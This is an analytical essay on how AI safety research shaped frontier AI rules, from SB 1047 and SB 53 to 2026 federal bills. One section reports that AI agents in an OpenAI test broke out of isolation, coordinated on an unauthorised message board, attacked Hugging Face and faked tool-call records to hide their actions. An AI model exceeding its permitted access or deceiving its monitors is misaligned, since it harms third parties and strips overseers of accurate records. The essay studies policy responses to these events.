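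A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more. The bill used both numbers and the order used only one, so the bill matches the paper more closely, although anyone could have made the same estimate by 2024. Opponents attacked the threshold. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size.

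Researchers were divided over the bill. Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that it would harm academic research and openly released models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Wiener had already softened it in August, partly at Anthropic's request, by dropping a proposed regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred.

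Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This objection resembled the researchers' own criticism of compute thresholds. Newsom may have found that criticism persuasive, but he also had well-funded opponents of the bill to satisfy, and a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He therefore seems to have used the criticism at least partly to justify a veto he had other reasons to issue.

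### The California report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop a better approach, working with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li was a predictable choice because she had opposed the bill. She had also co-written the 2024 essay on evidence-based AI policy, and Casper and colleagues list her among the authors whose industry ties the essay did not disclose.

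The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June, with Bommasani as one of two lead writers. The report neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It did not recommend that the state wait for proof of catastrophic harm, and it drew lessons from the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which had kept evidence of harm from the public. It mainly recommended that developers disclose more and that outsiders be able to check those disclosures.

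Wiener had introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added disclosure requirements that he said were based on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

| The report's recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model |
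| Developers should disclose how they obtain training data | Left out |
| Outsiders should assess the risks | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| The law should protect outside researchers who test models in good faith | Left out |
| The law should protect whistleblowers, and lawmakers should consider including contractors | Covers employees whose work concerns serious safety risks, but not contractors |
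| Developers should report incidents, and users should be able to | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; the public can report too |
| The law's scope should combine computation with other measures and adapt over time | 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a yearly review of the definitions |

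An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September. The law also omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

SB 53 is the best documented of the three cases. The report came before the disclosure rules, the texts match on several points, and lawmakers praised the working group's principles in the statute's findings. But SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so these ideas did not originate in the report. Wiener would probably have tried again without it, too. The report's most likely effect was to identify the parts of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom could accept and to give him a reason to sign them.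 This was valuable to Wiener because Newsom had already rejected SB 1047. However, company opposition could have led lawmakers to keep much the same parts. The two explanations are hard to separate because lawmakers left out the report's strongest recommendations for outside scrutiny.

Other states followed. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The journalist Karen Rubin reports that it requires developers of frontier models to be open about safety and report serious incidents, and that it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law. New York, like California, uses the 10^26 threshold, which remains in use even though the federal order that first gave it legal force has been revoked. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) already called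 it a standard. Once one government has adopted a threshold, others can copy it without re-examining the research behind it.

### What the successful proposals had in common

The proposals that succeeded often shared four features: they offered a ready-to-use number or clause, they cost developers little, a researcher helped with the drafting, and an official had asked for help.

| Proposal | Ready number or clause | Cost to developers | Researchers' part in drafting | Official request | Result |
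|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 reporting line | Yes | Low | RAND staff wrote drafts | From the White House | In force until January 2025 |
| Safety frameworks in the EU Code | Yes, in company policies | Moderate | Academics led the drafting | From the Commission | Adopted in 2025 |
| SB 53's disclosure rules | Yes, many from SB 1047 | Low | Academics wrote the report | From the governor | Signed in 2025 |
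| SB 53's compulsory audits | Yes | Moderate | Academics wrote the report | From the governor | Removed before passage |
| SB 1047 | Yes | High | A research non-profit's advocacy arm was a sponsor | None from the governor | Vetoed in 2024 |
| The Center for AI Policy's bill | Yes | High | Advocates wrote it | None | Never enacted |

Every proposal in the table had a ready text, so having one can't explain why some succeeded and others failed, though it may still be necessary. Wiener could not have added disclosure rules three weeks after the report if he had needed to invent them, but he could reuse clauses from SB 1047. A failed bill can provide text for later legislation, even if nobody counts this as influence.

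An official request helps, but it wasn't enough to save the audits. Lawmakers removed the audit clause even though Newsom had asked for the report, the report favoured outside assessment, and the clause would not have taken effect for more than four years. Cost to developers fits the American results better than any other factor, but the costs in the table are rough judgements, and companies' opposition is one of the few signs of how costly they expect a rule to be.

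The EU is the exception, because its rules are more demanding than the American ones and became law despite resistance from France, Germany and several large companies. Its institutions had been working on the AI Act since 2021, and the negotiators wanted to finish it and needed some rule for general-purpose models to reach a deal. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice were adding detail to an existing law, so they didn't have to find a politician willing to start one, as American researchers did.

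A proposal that places little burden on developers is also limited in what it can achieve. Most of the largest developers had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 partly requires what they were already doing. Under the law, a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework, and employees who report a danger have legal protection. But each company still decides what its framework contains. *Frontier AI Regulation* also discussed licences, under which a developer would need a regulator's permission to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. Both American governments and the EU have used the paper's simplest idea, a threshold based on computation, but none of them has adopted licences.

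## How much depends on events and elections?

In December 2026, more than three years after *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences for frontier models, a US senator proposed a law requiring them. The idea had changed very little, but American politics had turned against AI regulation and then partly back again. Since 2022, governments have received similar research under very different political conditions. Comparing those periods gives a rough idea of how much the research's influence depends on things researchers don't control.

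### ChatGPT and the British government in 2023

British ministers could have read about catastrophic risks from AI for most of a decade before they did much about them. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, date the concern in Britain to around 2012. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". (Anderljung led the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so this is partly an insider's history.)

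OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the government's position changed within a year:

- In March 2023, researchers and others published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.
- In April, the government promised £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI.
- On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
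- On 30 May, the same three executives joined hundreds of scientists in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- In June, Sunak announced a summit on AI safety.
- In November, Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration.

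The release of ChatGPT probably explains when the government acted, since the main arguments about catastrophic risk were already available in July 2022 and ministers had set them aside. It doesn't explain why the government created a safety institute, because a prime minister impressed by ChatGPT could have spent the whole £100 million on a British competitor.

Researchers seem to have made the difference there, because they knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities and very few civil servants did. The taskforce put Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board, brought in academics to direct its research, and worked with ARC Evals, which had already tested GPT-4.

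The companies made it easier for Sunak to take the risk of extinction seriously, because people who stood to make billions from AI had signed the warning. The companies also controlled the models, so the institute could test only what they agreed to share. This suited them better than a law would have. Britain, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier AI. Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate it, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

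The Lords committee had also suggested holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. This is weak evidence that the committee influenced Sunak, because it was concerned with ethics rather than catastrophe, and a summit is a fairly obvious idea for a country that wants a bigger role. But it does show that years can pass before a prime minister wants to act on a proposal.

### What survived the reversals of 2025

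Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Nobody had shown since the order was signed that frontier models were safe. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the next summit, in Paris, that he was not there "to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, and within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

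An election explains the American reversal much better than the British one. Labour had already been in power for seven months when Britain changed course, and its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was still praising Britain's leadership on AI safety in January. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, says that Britain was aligning itself with the new American priorities, which would mean the American election mattered more to British AI policy than Britain's own. The dates fit, but ministers also wanted AI to produce economic growth and might have changed course anyway.

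Rachovitsa also says that both institutes now deal only with security risks, meaning outside threats and malicious users, but this is an overstatement for the British institute. Its 2025 research agenda still covered models that escape human control, and in 2026 it was still measuring how fast AI abilities were growing. It kept its testing staff and its working relationships with AI companies, and it helped lead joint tests with other countries' institutes.

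Other subjects did worse. The British institute removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public materials. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told scientists who worked with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The United States also stayed out of two rounds of joint international testing.

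The capacity that survived was therefore mostly the part that a government could describe as national security, which was not necessarily the best research. But the Trump administration did keep CAISI open, and members of Congress now want to give it new powers over AI companies.

### Working with uninterested governments

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William and Mary, Kalish (2025) examines why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He argues that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but that competition between the two powers sidelined it. In the United States, the Biden administration's early interest gave way to pressure for deregulation. The Chinese state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national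 security first.

Rivalry can't be the whole explanation in the American case, because it was already intense under Biden, who restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year before he signed his order. It helps explain why proposals for restraint meet resistance under any president, but it explains less well why they failed in January 2025, when the main change was who held office. Kalish also finished his thesis in April 2025, close to the low point for AI safety in Washington, when it was hard to judge whether the field's influence would last.

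Jess Whittlestone's article in Transformer discusses what researchers can do in such a period. They can try to increase politicians' interest with better arguments, though she thinks this has limits. She also lists measures that serve a government's other goals, such as vaccines, better government monitoring of AI, which helps a ministry looking for commercial uses, and preparation for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, which any government would have to deal with. The British institute's survival somewhat supports this advice.

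Whittlestone also recommended drafting regulation that had no chance of passing yet, in case an AI incident suddenly revived interest. This turned out to be good advice about a year later.

Owen Daniels of CSET similarly said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. The framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Testing whether a model can break into computers doesn't obviously serve any of those goals. Democrats could combine such testing with the White House's goals in one bill, but that would be a bargain between two sides rather than a measure that serves both. Daniels doubts that Democrats can match the White House's aims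 and also satisfy their own voters.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the independent review

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had prompted the agents to attempt advanced hacking in an internal test, and they went on to attack a real company.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published an independent review on 26 August. According to MeriTalk's summary, the review found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also explored ways to hide their actions, such as faking "tool calls", the records of an agent's use of other software. The reviewers found successful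 fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though they described the faking as small-scale.

On 15 September, ten House members from both parties used these findings in a letter urging congressional leaders to advance AI legislation. They argued that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents and mentioned that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins.

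Research seldom reaches legislators this fast. Both groups already had people who studied how AI systems might evade human control, so they could publish a credible account five weeks after the disclosure. Without that account, Congress would have depended largely on what OpenAI chose to say.

But the review probably didn't change the position of the people who cited it. Three of the ten, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, had introduced bills on advanced AI in July, a month before the review appeared. They used it as ammunition in Weiss's sense, to support a position they already held. It may have had more influence on colleagues who read the letter and had not yet taken a position, but nobody seems to have asked them.

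### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A researcher with no new finding got a bigger reaction. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

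Far more eminent people had given much the same warning in the 2023 extinction statement. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic to speak out, and a politician can appreciate that without understanding any research. The July attack had also made his warning easier to believe. The attack and the warning came only seven weeks apart, so we can't tell how much effect either would have had alone.

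The warning also put some people off. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. According to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz nevertheless told a television audience that "this is scary stuff", and he was hoping to pass a bill on catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

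Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a pause in AI development, invited his colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Hinton is among the most famous scientists in the field, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so senators who came because of Coxon's post could question someone who had examined the evidence.

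### President Trump's response

In a 14 September post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said the government already had enough power over AI companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules. Senators were discussing such a bill, which would have required developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions, but they left for the election without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

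Even so, the Trump administration did intervene with the companies. In June it had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provided for outside safety auditors. The White House's "SI Force" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire the auditors.

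California's legislators had cut compulsory audits from SB 53 only a year earlier, so the summer's events seem to have moved even a hostile president towards something researchers had long wanted. But he kept it voluntary, and a later president could drop it as easily as he had dropped Biden's order.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

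The poll question combined AI with data centres, so it does not show that voters were worried about rogue AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many people may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills or a building site near their home. A new member who wants to please these voters could start with power prices and never address frontier models.

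The election also changed who in Congress will work on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, where he wants independently verified safety standards. After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group on AI safety. It plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on them, so researchers who investigate the next incident will have a group in Congress to contact.

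### Where the clauses in the federal bills came from

No federal law regulates the safety of frontier models, and as of early December Congress had not passed any of the bills that would. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills they consider most serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, as the Center for AI Policy's failed bill would have, and none would override stronger state laws.

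| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the House in July; Trahan has since proposed a revised version | House discussion draft | Senate proposal that Schiff announced that week |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Developers need approval before release |
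| Most distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Limits on how fast AI abilities grow | Licensing |

Some of the text in FRONTIER clearly came from California. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July text of FRONTIER, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same figures in almost the same words. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June did not include the words "single incident". The drafters therefore moved closer to California's wording as they revised the bill. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, also uses 50 people and $1 billion.

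FRONTIER also applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the same threshold in a 2025 bill that would have required government testing. Researchers can claim some credit for these clauses, but state legislators had selected and rewritten the research before Congress used it.

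*Frontier AI Regulation* is a more direct precedent for MONITOR's licences, but licences are common in other industries, and Schiff's staff could have taken the idea from medicines or aviation.

The most original part of SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI abilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Chinese and Western scientists made a similar request in Beijing in 2024, saying that no system should improve itself without explicit human approval. A more recent source is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself,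 as a direct response to that statement. Sponsors rarely credit a source so plainly, and in this case they credited company employees.

The Kill Switch Act shows how a quick response to an incident may not cover that incident. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Like SB 1047, it would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and both bills use a $100 million threshold for training costs. But the Act covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the Act might not have applied to it, a gap that a researcher who knew the details of the attack could have spotted quickly.

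### What earlier research contributed once attention came

Having draft text ready was probably the most important contribution. The FRONTIER text, which grew out of the June draft, is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure. The attack can explain why people paid attention to the bill, but not most of what the bill contained. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the June draft, but he did not say which changes came from that input.

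Companies also supply text. OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal rules by June, and in September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, borrowed Kingdon's metaphor: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Anthropic took its draft bill to legislators privately. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Such comparisons help a legislator who is considering two bills and knows that one came from a company it would regulate.

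Explanation was the next most important factor, mainly through the METR and Redwood review. Trusted people seem to have mattered more for using attention than for getting it, since Coxon was hardly known before September, but senators then wanted to hear from Hinton and Cotra.

Research contributed least to the methods the new rules would need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, warned in June that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The bills face the same difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expects that the private market for safety assessments under FRONTIER would take years to set up. Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months.

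The White House's deadline left only weeks. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor will have no agreed standard for deciding whether a frontier model is safe. This counts against the argument that only political will was missing, because the White House showed that will, or at least set a deadline, before there was an agreed method.

### What passage or failure would tell us

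The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the next one. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected.

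If Congress passes a law, the vote will be little evidence of research's influence, because an attack, an election and widespread public concern all came first. The clauses that survive would be better evidence. If Congress keeps disclosure and incident reports but drops everything expensive, as happened in California, cost to companies will remain the best explanation of what gets through.

Some strict clauses are poor tests of company power, though. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block unsafe models and placing independent evaluators inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. SAFE's liability rule is a better test because it would make developers pay when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, which gives companies an obvious financial reason to resist it.

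The influence of the METR and Redwood review could show up in a smaller detail, whether companies must report models that deceive the people monitoring them. California's and New York's laws count such deception as a safety incident, but the June draft in the House left it out. The reviewers then found agents faking their records. If the final law requires companies to report such deception, and the drafters' emails mention the review, researchers could reasonably claim to have influenced that clause. Without such emails, it would be just as likely that somebody had copied the clause from California.

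If Trump vetoed the bills, we would learn mostly about him. We would learn more about the role of research if sponsors had the votes but could not agree on what auditors should check, because that would suggest the necessary research was missing. The bills could also fail without a vote while committees argue over who controls them. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.
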